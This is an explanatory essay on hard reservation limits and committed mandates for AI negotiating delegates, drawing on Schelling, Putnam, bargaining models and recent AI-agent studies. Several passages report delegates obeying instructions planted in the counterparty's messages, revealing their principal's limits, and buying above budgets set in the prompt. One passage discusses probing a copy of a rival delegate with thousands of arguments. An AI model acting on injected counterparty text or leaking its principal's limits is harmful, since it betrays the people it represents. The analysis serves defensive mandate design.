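# Fixed negotiating mandates and hard reservation limits for AI bargaining delegates

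## What a fixed mandate is and what it rules out

A negotiating mandate is the instructions and authority that someone gives a representative before bargaining starts. Company boards give mandates to their buyers, clients give them to their lawyers, and governments give them to their trade negotiators. Some mandates are loose ("get a good price"). Others contain a hard limit, which the representative cannot exceed whatever anyone says during the talks. Diplomats and journalists often call this a red line.

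The representative may now be an AI system. Companies already use AI agents, programs built on language models that can act as well as write, to negotiate supplier contracts, according to *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can't* (2026), a report from the payments news site PYMNTS. In November 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet, which lets its agents pay merchants for a user, although the user must still approve each purchase. In *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, Wagman (2026) expects users to eventually approve only the instruction they give the agent, and not each purchase. Users would then have little to rely on except what the mandate rules out.

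### One sale

Suppose the seller of a used bicycle has a person or an AI bargain on their behalf. The seller is the principal, and the person or AI is the delegate. The buyer, or the buyer's own delegate, is the counterparty.

The seller would take as little as 100 for the bicycle, and the buyer would pay as much as 160. These are their reservation values, the worst terms at which each still prefers a deal to no deal. In the MIT course notes *More Terms in Negotiation*, Rowe ties a reservation value to the party's best alternative. If a bicycle shop has a standing offer of 100, the seller has no reason to accept less from anyone else.

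The bargaining range lies between the two reservation values, here from 100 to 160. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, described it as the outcomes that are all better for both sides than no agreement. The range can be empty: if the buyer would pay only 85, no price suits both sides and the talks should end without a sale. Breakdown is a different and worse outcome, in which talks end without a deal even though some deal would have benefited both sides.

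Surplus is the gain from a deal over no deal. At a price *p*, the seller gains *p* − 100 and the buyer gains 160 − *p*, so their gains always total 60. Inside the range, the price affects only how they split that 60.

Now the seller gives the delegate a floor. The table shows what two different floors do to the same offers.

| Price | Seller's surplus | Buyer's surplus | Floor of 100 | Floor of 140 |
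|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | −10 | 70 | blocks | blocks |
| 100 | 0 | 60 | allows | blocks |
| 130 | 30 | 30 | allows | blocks |
| 150 | 50 | 10 | allows | allows |

A floor of 100 prevents a sale at 90, which would leave the seller worse off than keeping the bicycle or taking it to the shop. It doesn't determine how much of the 60 above the floor the seller gets, so a delegate could sell at either 101 or 159 and still keep to the mandate.

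In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude models traded belongings for 69 of the company's employees in four parallel versions of the same market. A broken folding bike went from the same seller to the same buyer for $65 when a stronger model (Claude Opus 4.5) sold it and for $38 when a weaker one (Claude Haiku 4.5) did. Every participant had a budget of $100, so a cap at the buyer's budget would have allowed either price. Anthropic picked out the bike as a striking case. Across the 161 items that sold at least twice, the stronger model got $2.68 more on average as a seller, and the median price was $12. The people represented by the weaker model did not seem to notice their disadvantage.

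A price limit also doesn't restrict the other terms of a deal. Wagman imagines a family that gives its agent $5,000 for a vacation. The agent stays within the budget, but it books nonrefundable flights on the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach, then accepts an airline's counteroffer that drops the checked bags. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Put Corporate Card Spending Rules to the Test* (2026) describes the same problem at companies, where an agent can stay under a card's spending limit and still exceed its authority to buy. In the bicycle sale, a delegate that accepts 105 and includes free delivery, which costs the seller 15, meets the price floor but leaves the seller with 90.

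A mandate can limit the subjects a delegate may discuss as well as the prices it may accept. Schelling's example is a team of tariff negotiators whose instructions cover only cheese and automobiles. The other side gains nothing by making threats about a third tariff, because the team has no authority to discuss it.

### Protective and committed limits

"Red line" and "bottom line" are names for two different tools, and a good deal of confusion comes from treating them as one.

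A protective limit is set at the principal's true reservation value, 100 in the bicycle sale, to prevent a deal worse than none. If the principal has set it correctly, it blocks only offers that the principal would have turned down anyway. It works whether or not the buyer knows about it, but the seller is usually better off if the buyer does not, because a buyer who learns that the delegate will take 100 can offer 100 and wait. In *Faithful Delegates?*, a test of AI negotiating delegates, Liu (2026) scripted the counterparty to offer the delegate's reservation value once the delegate discloses it, and then to stay there. Liu concedes that this is harsher than the behavior of current language models, which often fail to exploit a limit they have learned.

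A committed limit is tighter than the true reservation value, and the principal shows it to the counterparty to win better terms. Suppose the seller forbids the delegate to go below 140 and the buyer can see that the delegate cannot override this limit. The buyer must then choose between paying 140, for a gain of 20, and going without the bicycle. Schelling gave the classic argument that binding oneself in this way can improve a bargainer's terms. He distinguished it from bluffing, in which the bargainer asserts a reservation price without making it true. A delegate who announces 140 but has private permission to go down to 100 is only stating an opening position.

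Committing to a high floor can prevent a worthwhile deal if the seller has overestimated the buyer's reservation value. If that value is 130, the floor of 140 ends the talks and the parties lose a joint surplus of 30. A protective floor of 100 would not have caused this breakdown.

One of the two tools should be kept secret and the other disclosed, so one number cannot serve as both. If the seller reveals its true floor of 100, it gives the buyer a reason to offer only 100. If it instead sets a floor of 140 and hides it, the floor still blocks a sale at 130 but gives the buyer no particular reason to raise the offer.

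*Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, an essay that Krier, a policy lead at Google DeepMind, wrote in a personal capacity, shows how easily protective and committed limits can be confused. Krier pictures the AI delegates of 10,000 residents forming a coalition that names one "non-negotiable" price for accepting a factory's pollution. That word could describe either kind of limit. The limit is protective if the price is the sum of the least that each resident would accept, and committed if the coalition has padded that sum. A padded price may drive off a factory owner who would have paid the true amount. Krier recognizes this danger in another scheme, in which homeowners privately enter their minimums and software turns them into a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. Krier argues that homeowners have reason to be honest there because overstating their minimums mainly risks losing the deal.

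### Three ways to fix a limit

The simplest way to fix an AI delegate's limit is to state it in the prompt, the text the model receives before the talks begin. In *TERMS-Bench*, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instruct a buyer's delegate never to accept a price above its reservation price, and tell it that such a deal scores below zero while no deal scores zero.

Instructions from an ordinary principal are messier. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) includes a briefing for the sale of a 2019 Honda Civic with an asking price of $15,000. The owner's absolute minimum is $12,000, but the delegate should go that low only for a buyer who is clearly serious and has walked away from other options. If the buyer offers less than $11,500, the delegate should politely end the conversation. It must not reveal that a minimum exists. The buyer opens by asking for the lowest price the seller would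 take. The delegate has to judge whether the buyer is serious, largely from what the buyer tells it, and it has to keep talking to someone who offers $11,800 without accepting that price. The model also receives the buyer's messages as text, just as it received the instructions, and *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that some models did buy above budgets that existed only in the prompt.

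A principal can instead put the limit in a mechanism that the delegate cannot override. Schelling mentions time locks on bank vaults and trucks with signs stating that the driver does not control the alarm and lock. Threatening the driver is pointless because the driver cannot open the truck. The equivalent for an AI delegate is a separate program that checks every binding step and blocks an acceptance at 90, whatever the counterparty has led the model to believe. A payment card with a spending cap works in much the same way. The guard that Liu tried checked binding actions but not messages, so a delegate could still reveal its limit in conversation.

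The remaining option is a limit that the delegate can pass only with the principal's approval. Liu's mandates contain two thresholds. For the bicycle, these might let the delegate accept 130 or more on its own, require it to ask before accepting anything between 100 and 130, and forbid it to accept less than 100. This flexibility is useful because reservation values can change during the talks. If the bicycle shop raises its offer to 120 halfway through, a floor fixed at 100 will not stop the delegate from selling at 105. In 30% of Liu's situations, the simulated principal tightens the reservation value partway through. The drawback of requiring approval is that a buyer who cannot persuade the delegate may still be able to persuade the seller.

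Ratification is a related safeguard, in which the principal approves a finished deal before it binds. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026) includes an example in which two sides are dividing $100. A delegate tentatively agrees to give up $43 and keep $57, then asks its user to approve that exact deal. The user consents, partly because $57 is better than getting nothing without a deal, and partly because the user had already authorized a concession of $43. The comparison with zero offers only weak protection, since a deal that kept just $5 would also have passed.

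A principal can combine all of these and use any of them for either a protective or a committed limit. The choice matters more for a committed limit, because the counterparty has to be able to see that the delegate is bound, and a private instruction in a prompt is poor evidence of that.

### Why AI delegates raise the matter

Counterparties can persuade human delegates too, and mandates are far older than computers. But AI delegates are also open to forms of persuasion that would seldom work on a lawyer. In Liu's tests, the models followed an instruction planted in the counterparty's message in 5% to 57% of the episodes that contained one, depending on the model.

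They may also bargain far more often than any person could. Shahidi and colleagues, in *The Coasean Singularity?*, expect AI agents to dramatically cut the costs of searching, negotiating and transacting. Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for the British research funder ARIA, hopes for agents that act as "faithful representatives" and negotiate cheaply on people's behalf. Krier writes of "a million micro-transactions in the background." Nobody can review a million deals, so the principal has to rely on the mandate, and any mistake in it repeats. In Project Deal, a much smaller case, delegates worked from interviews of under ten minutes and closed 186 deals without human sign-off in the version of the market that counted. One participant ended up with a duplicate of a snowboard he already owned.

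Some proposed bargains could also be very hard to undo. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) considers deals made before or early in an "intelligence explosion," a period in which AI drives extremely fast technological change. Some would divide future resources, including those in space, between great powers. Others would move wealth between people depending on how open moral questions turn out.

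Forethought's worked example shows how little a protective limit can settle when the stakes are this large. Two powers each hold 10 units of resources and have even odds of dominating the other. The winner would end up with 10,000 units and the loser with 1. If each side cares about the order of magnitude of its holdings (logarithmic utility, in the economists' term), then

½ log 10,000 + ½ log 1 = log 100,

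so the gamble is worth the same to each as a guaranteed 100 units. That is the reservation value. Forethought uses the figure to show how attractive an even split of 5,000 each would be. It also implies that a floor at the true reservation value would exclude only the bottom 1% of the total, leaving every split from 100 to 9,900 open to bargaining.

The reservation value may itself be a mistake. Forethought gives the example of the vouchers that the Russian government distributed to all citizens in the 1990s. Each was a share of national wealth, but most people sold theirs almost at once for trivial sums. If they had first written down the least they would accept, that limit would probably have stopped few of the sales. Some of the safeguards that Forethought discusses don't depend on anyone's valuation. A rule that nobody may stake more than, say, 10% of their eventual claim on future resources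 limits the loss from a bad deal even if the person making it has no idea what the claim is worth. Another safeguard is to let agreements expire and renegotiate them in stages, though whichever side has grown stronger in the meantime will then get better terms.

### The question in two halves

A hard limit protects a principal only if two conditions are met. First, the delegate must not cross the limit under pressure, through trickery or by misreading its instructions. Second, the counterparty must not be able to gain as much by influencing where and how the principal sets the limit. The buyer of the bicycle may find that the seller's delegate refuses to go below 100. But if the seller heard from the buyer a week earlier that the frame is cracked, the seller may set the limit at 70 instead, and a perfectly obedient delegate will then accept 75.

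## The theory of tied hands: Schelling's argument and its conditions

Thomas Schelling, an American economist, argued that a committed limit can benefit the principal even though it takes choices away from the delegate, including deals that the principal would have been glad to accept. He hit on the idea in graduate school while reading reviews of an early book on game theory, the mathematical study of decisions that depend on what other people decide. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, a short memoir from 1993, he recalls seeing it at work during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations for the Marshall Plan. He published the argument in a 1956 essay, which he reprinted in a book in 1960. According to Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, that book led game theorists to study who can bind themselves and who knows what, questions that much of their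 earlier work had left out.

### A range with no resting place

Schelling's main example is the sale of a house. The principal is the buyer, so the limit is a ceiling rather than a floor. All prices below are in thousands of dollars. The house is worth 20 to the buyer. Schelling gives no reservation value for the seller, so let it be 14, which makes the bargaining range 14 to 20.

Even if each side knows the other's limit, the price isn't settled. The buyer would pay 17 rather than lose the house, the seller would take 15 rather than lose the sale, and each knows this about the other. Whatever price they name, at least one of them would have conceded more if pressed, and the other knows it. Each will concede only when convinced that the other won't, and knowing the limits gives neither of them a reason to believe that. Schelling concluded that the outcome must depend on tactics.

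The buyer could announce that 16 is the most they will pay, but the seller knows the house is worth 20 to the buyer. A true claim is easier to prove than a false one. A person can prove their income with audited books or their health with a doctor's report, but no such evidence exists for a made-up ceiling. So the buyer has to make the ceiling true. If they like the house because it is near their business, they could move the business far enough away that the house really is worth only 16 to them. The seller would then believe them, but the buyer would be paying 16 for something worth 16 and would gain nothing.

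### Making the ceiling true

The buyer does better by making an enforceable bet with a third party, under which they forfeit 5 if they pay more than 16 for the house. Buying at 17 would then cost 22, which is more than the house is worth, while buying at 16 would leave a gain of 4. The house is as useful to the buyer as before, but the bet lowers their reservation value from 20 to 16, so the seller can either take 16 or keep the house.

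For the ceiling to hold, the forfeit must be at least 4, the difference between the house's value of 20 and the ceiling of 16. With a forfeit of only 3, the buyer would still agree to a price of 16.5, because the total of 19.5 is below 20, and the seller could hold out for almost 17.

In Schelling's other version of the example, a board of directors authorizes an agent to pay no more than 16 for a house, and the board's constitution prevents it from meeting again for several months. Even if the seller persuaded the agent that the house was a bargain at 18, the agent would have no authority to pay it. This is the closest precedent for an AI delegate with a hard limit. The limit works because the agent obeys it and the board cannot soon change it. If the board could meet tomorrow, the seller would ask the agent to go back for new instructions.

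Distance can bind a negotiator, as the board's calendar does. A principal can send an offer with a messenger who will be too far from home for any reply to arrive before the deadline. Reputation can also bind negotiators. Union officials who want $2 an hour, and expect management to offer $1.60, may tell their members that only incompetent negotiators would come back with much less than $2. The officials then can't accept so little without risking their own positions, and management can see this. Schelling makes a similar point about governments that negotiate under a law when the legislature won't reconvene in time to change it.

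### What the tactic requires

The commitment must be irrevocable, and Schelling points out that the bet in his own example may not be. The seller can find the third party, offer a modest sum for releasing the buyer, and threaten to sell at 16 if the third party refuses. At that price the buyer owes no forfeit, so the third party should accept the offer, since a few hundred dollars is better than nothing. The buyer's reservation value then returns to 20 and the haggling starts again.

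A forfeit only moves money between people, so the people involved can always agree to cancel it. Schelling suggests ways to prevent this. The third party might be expensive to reach, or the buyer might bet with so many people that nobody could gather them all. He also imagines firms that specialize in holding such commitments and would lose their business if they ever renegotiated one. A company that enforces spending limits on AI agents could play that part if it would lose more by releasing one customer than it could earn.

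The counterparty must also be able to see the limit. Like the hidden floor in the bicycle sale, a secret ceiling of 16 would only block a sale at 17, so a sensible buyer would quietly authorize 17. The seller can work this out too, so has no reason to believe a delegate who merely claims to have a ceiling. *Game-Playing Agents* (Katz, 1991) shows more generally that contracts the other side can't observe don't work as commitments if two conditions hold: everyone knows that some contract would solve the usual problems of managing an agent, and the principal and agent have the same preferences about income and effort. Katz also shows that the result can fail when these conditions don't hold.

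Showing the counterparty the limit is of little use unless they understand what it implies. Schelling borrows the legal idea of the "last clear chance", which identifies the person who could still have prevented an accident. A driver who speeds up until they cannot stop gets the right of way only if the other driver notices in time. In the sale, the seller has to realize that the buyer's side can do nothing more and the sale depends on the seller alone.

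Vague wording can also undo a commitment. Schelling describes bargainers who release an opponent from a commitment by arguing about what its terms mean, or who replace a disputed wage with fringe benefits that nobody can convert into a wage. The seller of the house might propose 16 for the building and 2 for the curtains and garden furniture. If the mandate limits only "the price of the house", the delegate can agree to pay 18 and still comply, so the ceiling doesn't protect the buyer. The ceiling also fails as a bargaining tool, because a seller who has read the mandate and noticed the gap has no reason to settle for 16 in total.

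People also find it hard to hold firm at an arbitrary number. Schelling asks why anyone would believe that $2.07½ an hour is a final position when $2.02¼ would be just as good a place to stop. Round numbers and stated principles ("wages rise with the cost of living") are easier to defend. This difficulty is mostly a matter of human resolve, and a program can hold to a limit of $15,370 as firmly as to one of $15,000.

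Finally, a party must commit before the other side does. Schelling imagines a society in which adding "cross my heart" to an offer makes it absolutely binding. The first party to say it, at a price the other side will just accept, gets all the gain from the deal. If the seller has already committed to 19 when the buyer commits to a ceiling of 16, the talks break down, as they do if both commit at once.

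Schelling thought it remarkable that people and nations had no simple, universal way of making such commitments. The methods were mostly ambiguous or available only occasionally, and often to only one side. He also warned that a bargainer who finds one may fix a position the other side cannot reach.

### The price of not knowing the seller

The size of that danger depends on what the buyer knows. In the easy case, the buyer is sure that the seller's reservation value is 14. If they split the surplus equally, the price is 17 and the buyer gains 3. If the buyer instead commits to a limit of 14, the seller can do no better than accept (a limit a few dollars higher would remove any doubt), and the buyer gains 6.

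Now suppose the buyer knows only that the seller's reservation value lies somewhere between 10 and 20, with every value equally likely. The buyer commits to a single take-it-or-leave-it price *L*. The seller accepts if its reservation value is below *L*, which has a probability of (*L* − 10)/10, and the buyer then gains 20 − *L*. The buyer's expected gain is

(20 − *L*)(*L* − 10)/10.

This is highest at *L* = 15, where the buyer has an even chance of gaining 5 and so expects 2.5. The table compares this limit with others, and with an equal split in which the two sides reach every worthwhile deal.

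| Buyer's limit | Chance of a deal | Buyer's expected gain | Seller's expected gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 20% | 1.6 | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| 14 | 40% | 2.4 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| 15 | 50% | 2.5 | 1.25 | 3.75 |
| 16 | 60% | 2.4 | 1.8 | 4.2 |
| 18 | 80% | 1.6 | 3.2 | 4.8 |
| None (equal split) | 100% | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5 |

Even the best limit gives the buyer no more than an equal split would, because the larger share of each completed deal only makes up for the half of deals that fail. The seller's expected gain falls by half, and the combined gain falls from 5 to 3.75. The buyer also has little reason to insist on exactly 15, since raising the limit to 16 lowers the buyer's expected gain by only 0.1 and raises the seller's by 0.55.

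The comparison overstates the gains from haggling, since real negotiators without fixed limits also miss some worthwhile deals. The exact tie also depends on the buyer knowing little about the seller's reservation value. If the buyer knew that value was between 13 and 15, a limit of 15 would never prevent a deal, and the buyer would gain 5 every time, compared with an average of 3 from splitting the surplus equally.

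So the tactic works better for a buyer who is well informed about the seller, which gives the seller a reason to mislead. A seller who would take 14 might convince the buyer beforehand that the figure is between 16 and 18. The buyer's best limit is then 18. The delegate will enforce it, and the seller will collect 4 more than it needed.

### Which kind of limit is the seller looking at?

A buyer who reveals a protective ceiling of 20 invites a demand for 20, and a visible committed ceiling has the same effect. If the buyer commits to 16 and the seller would have taken 14, the seller now knows that 16 is available and will hold out for it. The buyer still pays far less than 20 but loses the chance to pay 14 or 15. A committed limit therefore works best when set at the other side's reservation value, which is the number that side tries hardest to hide.

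The seller often can't tell what kind of limit it faces. One buyer may have a ceiling of 16 because the house is worth 16 to them, while another would pay 20 but has committed to 16. Both accept 16 and refuse 17. If neither can change the ceiling, the difference doesn't matter to the seller, who will either get 16 or make no sale.

Whether the ceiling can move matters a great deal. The committed buyer would gain 3 by raising it to 17, while the buyer with the true limit would lose 1. A patient seller can therefore wait, since only the committed buyer has a reason to come back with a better offer. But by waiting, the seller risks losing the buyer with the true limit, who may buy another house in the meantime.

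The buyer's evidence can also help the seller tell a true limit from a committed one. A surveyor's report on the roof or the asking price of a similar house nearby bears on what this house is worth to the buyer, while the board's calendar or a copy of the delegate's code bears only on whether the ceiling will hold. A seller who gets plenty of proof that the ceiling is firm, but none that the house is worth so little to the buyer, can reasonably suspect a committed limit. A buyer with a true limit of 16 should therefore show why the house is worth no more than that to them, as well as how the limit is enforced.

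Using an AI delegate worsens the conflict between visibility and secrecy, because the evidence that proves the public limit may also expose the private one. Suppose the principal's prompt states the public ceiling of 16 and the true value of 20, and the seller asks to inspect it. Showing the prompt would prove the ceiling but also reveal that the buyer could pay more. A better design would keep the true value out of everything the counterparty may examine. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organizations whose AI agents deal with one another, recommends tools that certify a claim without revealing the underlying details. For instance, an agent could prove that it has enough money without disclosing its account balance.

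### Putnam's two tables

Diplomats have long had to guess whether the other side's limits are real. Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, described diplomacy as a game at two tables. At the first, negotiators bargain with each other. At the second, each faces the people at home who must ratify the deal, such as a parliament, a ministry, or union members. They can accept or reject the deal, but if they change it, the negotiators have to start again. Putnam called the set of deals they would approve the "win-set". A deal is possible only if it lies in both sides' win-sets.

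Suppose a cooperative with nine members is buying the house, and the highest prices they would each approve are 13, 15, 16, 17, 18, 19, 20, 21 and 22. The seller's reservation value is again 14. If the cooperative decides by simple majority, it can ratify any price up to 18, since five members would accept that. If its rules require two-thirds, six members must agree and the highest price is 17, so the seller can no longer get 17.5 however well it argues. If the rules require unanimity, the highest price is 13, which is below the seller's reservation value, and no deal is possible.

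The cooperative's stricter rule first improved its terms and then destroyed the deal. Putnam makes the same point with a diagram in which one side's win-set shrinks twice while the other side's stays the same. A negotiator with a small win-set can truthfully say that a concession would never pass at home. During the Panama Canal talks, the American secretary of state repeatedly reminded the Panamanians that 67 senators would have to accept the treaty. But a small win-set also makes breakdown more likely and raises the risk of what Putnam calls involuntary defection, in which a negotiator makes a promise in good faith and the people at home refuse to honor it.

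Putnam's cases suggest that outsiders judge these limits badly. At the 1978 Bonn summit, the West German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, agreed to a fiscal stimulus that he had publicly resisted but privately favored. Only his closest advisers suspected that he favored it, and most American officials did not understand his domestic strategy. Putnam also cites a study of international crises by Snyder and Diesing, who found that governments seldom tried to assess each other's internal politics and did poorly when they tried.

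Negotiators have good reason to exploit this ignorance by exaggerating how few deals their side will accept. But they can only exaggerate so far, because a counterparty who doubts that a deal will pass wants better terms to make up for the risk, and may pretend to have doubts to get them. A negotiator benefits most when the counterparty believes that the proposed deal is sure to pass and that anything slightly worse for the negotiator's side would fail. In 1978, President Carter worked hard to convince Schmidt that ending controls on American oil prices immediately was politically impossible, but that ending them by 1981 was possible. A negotiator can also put a draft agreement to a vote and let it fail, which is slower but harder to dismiss.

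Fixing the mandate in advance has another drawback when the principal is a group that disagrees about more than price. In Putnam's example, 45% of the group would accept deal A but not deal B, another 45% would accept B but not A, and the remaining 10% prefer B but would accept either. Either deal would pass with 55% if the group voted on it as a finished agreement, and B would win a vote between the two. If the group instructs its delegate to accept only B, and the other side can accept only A, the talks fail even though a majority of the group would have ratified A.

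Putnam adds that a country might bargain better if its chief negotiator were "a mere clerk" with no power to concede anything, and that diplomats are therefore sensible to refuse to deal with a counterpart of lower rank. An AI delegate with a hard limit is in the clerk's position, and its counterparties can respond as the diplomats do, by asking for a person with the authority to decide or for proof before the talks begin that the delegate has some room to concede.

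### What could make a delegate's limit believable

*Commitment games with conditional information revelation* suggests that computer systems could become much better than people at showing each other how they work and at making conditional promises. If so, AI delegates might satisfy Schelling's conditions more often than people do. The most fully developed version of this idea is the open-source game, which *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) defines as a game in which each player submits a program that reads the other player's source code and then chooses an action. Each program can see the other player's commitment in the code, so it doesn't need to trust that player's word.

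Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, explain how programs that can read each other's code can cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In that game, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. One program, CliqueBot, cooperates only if the other program's code is identical to its own. Two players who submit CliqueBot will cooperate, and neither gains by switching to another program, because the remaining CliqueBot would then defect. A more robust program, DupocBot, searches for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate, and defects if it finds none within a set length. Two copies of DupocBot also cooperate if the allowed length is great enough.

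In the house example, a buyer could submit a program that visibly rejects every price above 14. The seller's program would read it and find that accepting 14 is its best option, unless the seller had written it to refuse such offers.

But today's AI delegates are not short programs that anyone can read. As Duclaux and colleagues note, a counterparty may be able to send questions to a deployed model without seeing its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behavior. Even access to the weights might not help much. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, a forum post from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, argues that advanced AI systems may be as opaque to one another as human brains are. One reader replied that two such systems could run copies of each other in made-up situations to see how they behave. That would provide some evidence, but a seller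 with a copy of the buyer's delegate could also try thousands of arguments on it in private and bring the one that works to the real talks. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025), summarizing earlier research, notes that the ability to simulate the other side can leave players worse off by making new threats possible.

A more promising approach is to make the limit believable without making the model readable. The forum post points out that a simple automatic device can be far more transparent than the intelligent agent that sets it up. Its example is a Soviet system that was apparently built to launch a nuclear response from sensor readings with little human involvement. The Soviet authorities barely mentioned it to outsiders, so it failed Schelling's condition of visibility. Simple devices also can't adapt when something unexpected happens, and a clever principal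 may find a way around them.

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) proposes a more capable device of this kind. The delegate works inside a program called the Airlock. Before each action, the delegate must supply a mathematical proof that the action respects a signed contract, which might set a total budget, for example. The Airlock carries out the action only if the proof is correct. Both parties can check beforehand that the computer is running the agreed software. The seller doesn't need to know how the buyer's model reasons, or whether someone has tricked it, because the guarantee doesn't depend on the model.

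The contract still has to express what the parties mean. Ciliberto and colleagues give the example of a travel contract in which the parties require a flight and a hotel but forget to require matching dates. They also recognize that reliable commitments can make threats more credible. Schelling would have expected this, since the ability to commit helps an extortionist as much as an honest buyer.

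### The principal can change the mandate

Even a perfect guard binds only the delegate, so the seller also has to consider what the buyer might do. A signed mandate can prove that the buyer authorized no more than 14 on Monday, but the buyer could still sign another mandate on Tuesday or send a second delegate with more generous instructions.

Including the seller in the contract doesn't solve this. The parties to a contract can usually agree to replace it, and if the talks stall at 14, both may want to. Schelling insisted that the adversary must not have the power to release the bargainer from the commitment. The buyer could instead promise someone else a large forfeit if the buyer ever purchases this house for more than 14, through any delegate. But that is Schelling's bet again, and the seller can try to pay for the buyer's release.

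*Delegated Bargaining and Renegotiation* (Bester and Sákovics, 2000) models a seller whose intermediary can break off talks with a buyer to renegotiate its own instructions. Because each interruption takes time, the intermediary's instructions still commit it to some extent. In this model, delegation always brings some gain if the players are patient enough. An AI delegate can message its principal in a second, and if another program has the authority to answer, the delay almost disappears. The commitment is stronger when the principal cannot be reached, for example on a long flight without internet access.

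Bester and Sákovics also found that the gains from delegation shrink as searching for trading partners becomes more efficient. A seller who can quickly find other buyers has little reason to give in to a stubborn one. This finding counts against committed limits for AI delegates in particular, because Shahidi and colleagues expect easier search to be one of the main benefits of using them.

Good safety practice can also weaken a commitment. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends binding devices such as smart contracts, agreements that software carries out automatically. It also recommends that the principal approve irreversible or high-value transactions, and that large deals include a cancellation period so that the victim of an exploitative agreement can contest it. The approval step weakens a limit if the principal can approve exceptions to it. If the principal can only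 accept or reject deals at 14 or below, the seller gains nothing by appealing to them, and by Putnam's argument the extra veto may even help the buyer. Cancellation periods make any hard bargain less secure, because a seller who gave in at 14 may later try to undo the sale.

Suppose the buyer has committed to 15 and the seller's reservation value turns out to be 16. The breakdown wastes a surplus of 4, and the buyer would gladly issue a new mandate at 18. If sellers expect this, even one who would have taken 10 will refuse 15 and wait for the new mandate, so the commitment no longer works. A protective ceiling of 20 doesn't have this problem. The buyer has no reason to raise it unless the house turns out to be worth more than the buyer thought, so sellers otherwise gain nothing by waiting for a higher one.

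## The theory when both sides send delegates with fixed limits

If only the buyer can commit, the buyer can take most of the surplus. Schelling also considered what happens when both sides can commit but neither learns of the other's commitment in time. Suppose the buyer and seller of the house bargain by letter. A letter binds its writer once signed, but the other side learns of it only when it arrives. The buyer signs a letter refusing to pay more than 15 (again in thousands of dollars). Before it arrives, the seller signs one refusing to take less than 19. The house is worth 20 to the buyer and 14 to the seller, so any price in between would have suited both, but no price now satisfies both letters.

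Each side must therefore consider that the other may already have signed. The table gives the buyer's gain first and the seller's second, assuming they settle at 17 if neither commits.

| | Seller waits | Seller commits to 19 |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer waits | 3, 3 | 1, 5 |
| Buyer commits to 15 | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |

Game theorists call this kind of game Chicken, after two drivers who speed toward each other to see who swerves. The buyer should commit if the seller will wait, and wait if the seller will commit, but the buyer doesn't know which it will be. Suppose each side commits with probability *p*. Neither has a reason to change its behavior when committing and waiting pay equally well:

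5(1 − *p*) = *p* + 3(1 − *p*), so *p* = 2/3.

The letters then cross with probability 4/9, and each side gains 1.67 on average. If neither side could commit, each would gain 3.

Schelling thought that the advantage may go to a party that everyone knows can't receive messages, because news of the other side's commitment can't deter it from making its own. Not knowing how the other side commits itself can help for the same reason. The other side then knows that it can prevent a stalemate only by not committing itself.

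### When a party might be able to back down

Real commitments sometimes fail, but the economist Vincent Crawford showed in 1982 that rational parties can still end up without a deal. *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (Dutta, 2011) sets out a simplified version of his model. Two parties dividing 100 announce their demands at the same time. If the demands add up to more than 100, each party privately learns whether it can back down. With probability *q* it cannot, and otherwise it can do so without penalty. If both back down, they meet halfway.

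Suppose *q* is 20% and both parties plan to demand 50, but the first considers demanding 60 instead. There is a 64% chance that both can retreat, in which case the first party gets 55. There is a 16% chance that only the first party is stuck, in which case it gets 60, and a 16% chance that only the second is stuck, in which case the first gets 50. In the remaining 4% of cases, both are stuck and get nothing. The first party therefore averages 52.8, more than the 50 it would get by demanding 50. But the second party can make the same calculation. If both demand 60, each averages 48, and a party that went back to 50 alone would average only 43.2.

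Dutta proves that for any *q* there is an equilibrium (a pattern in which neither party gains by changing its own behavior alone) where the parties' probability of failing to agree is *q*². When commitments are weak (*q* below one half), every equilibrium carries some risk of failure, because a party that will probably be able to retreat has little to lose by trying to commit.

Political leaders often commit by making public promises, and they lose support if they break them. Leventoğlu and Tarar (2005), in *Prenegotiation Public Commitment in Domestic and International Bargaining*, found that such promises give a negotiator leverage. But if both negotiators would lose a similar amount of support by retreating, they face a prisoner's dilemma in which both make high demands. Suppose two leaders are dividing a surplus of 6. Each promises voters 5, they settle at 3 each, and each loses support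 worth 1 for breaking the promise. Both would have done better if neither had made a promise, but if only one had made a promise, that leader would have won a larger share.

*Public commitment in crisis bargaining*, a later article by the same two researchers, found that war becomes possible when both sides use public commitments for leverage, even if neither has private information. Both results give negotiators a reason to talk in secret. Schelling had also noticed that if both parties fear a stalemate, they may try to enforce an agreement on secrecy so that neither can stake its reputation on a demand.

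### When backing down costs more the further one retreats

The outlook improves if both sides know the penalty for retreating and the penalty grows with the size of the concession. Dutta (2012), in *Essays on the Impact of Commitment on Bargaining and Efficiency*, analyzes a single round of such bargaining. Suppose two companies are dividing 100, and each loses 1 for every unit it retreats from its demand. Company A demands 80, which leaves 20 for company B. Anticipating this, B demands 45, so the demands exceed the total by 25. If B backed down, it would get 20 but lose 25, which is worse than no deal. If A backed down, it would get 55 and lose 25, for a net gain of 30. A will therefore concede, and B gets 45 instead of 20.

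A's large demand has strengthened B's commitment, because B would get so little by retreating. In this example, neither company can hold on to more than two-thirds of the total. If A's cost of retreating were three times as high and B's stayed the same, A would get between 60% and 80%. As both costs rise, the range of possible splits narrows toward a single split in which the companies' shares are proportional to their costs. Since the companies can foresee all this, they choose compatible demands, and negotiations don't break down.

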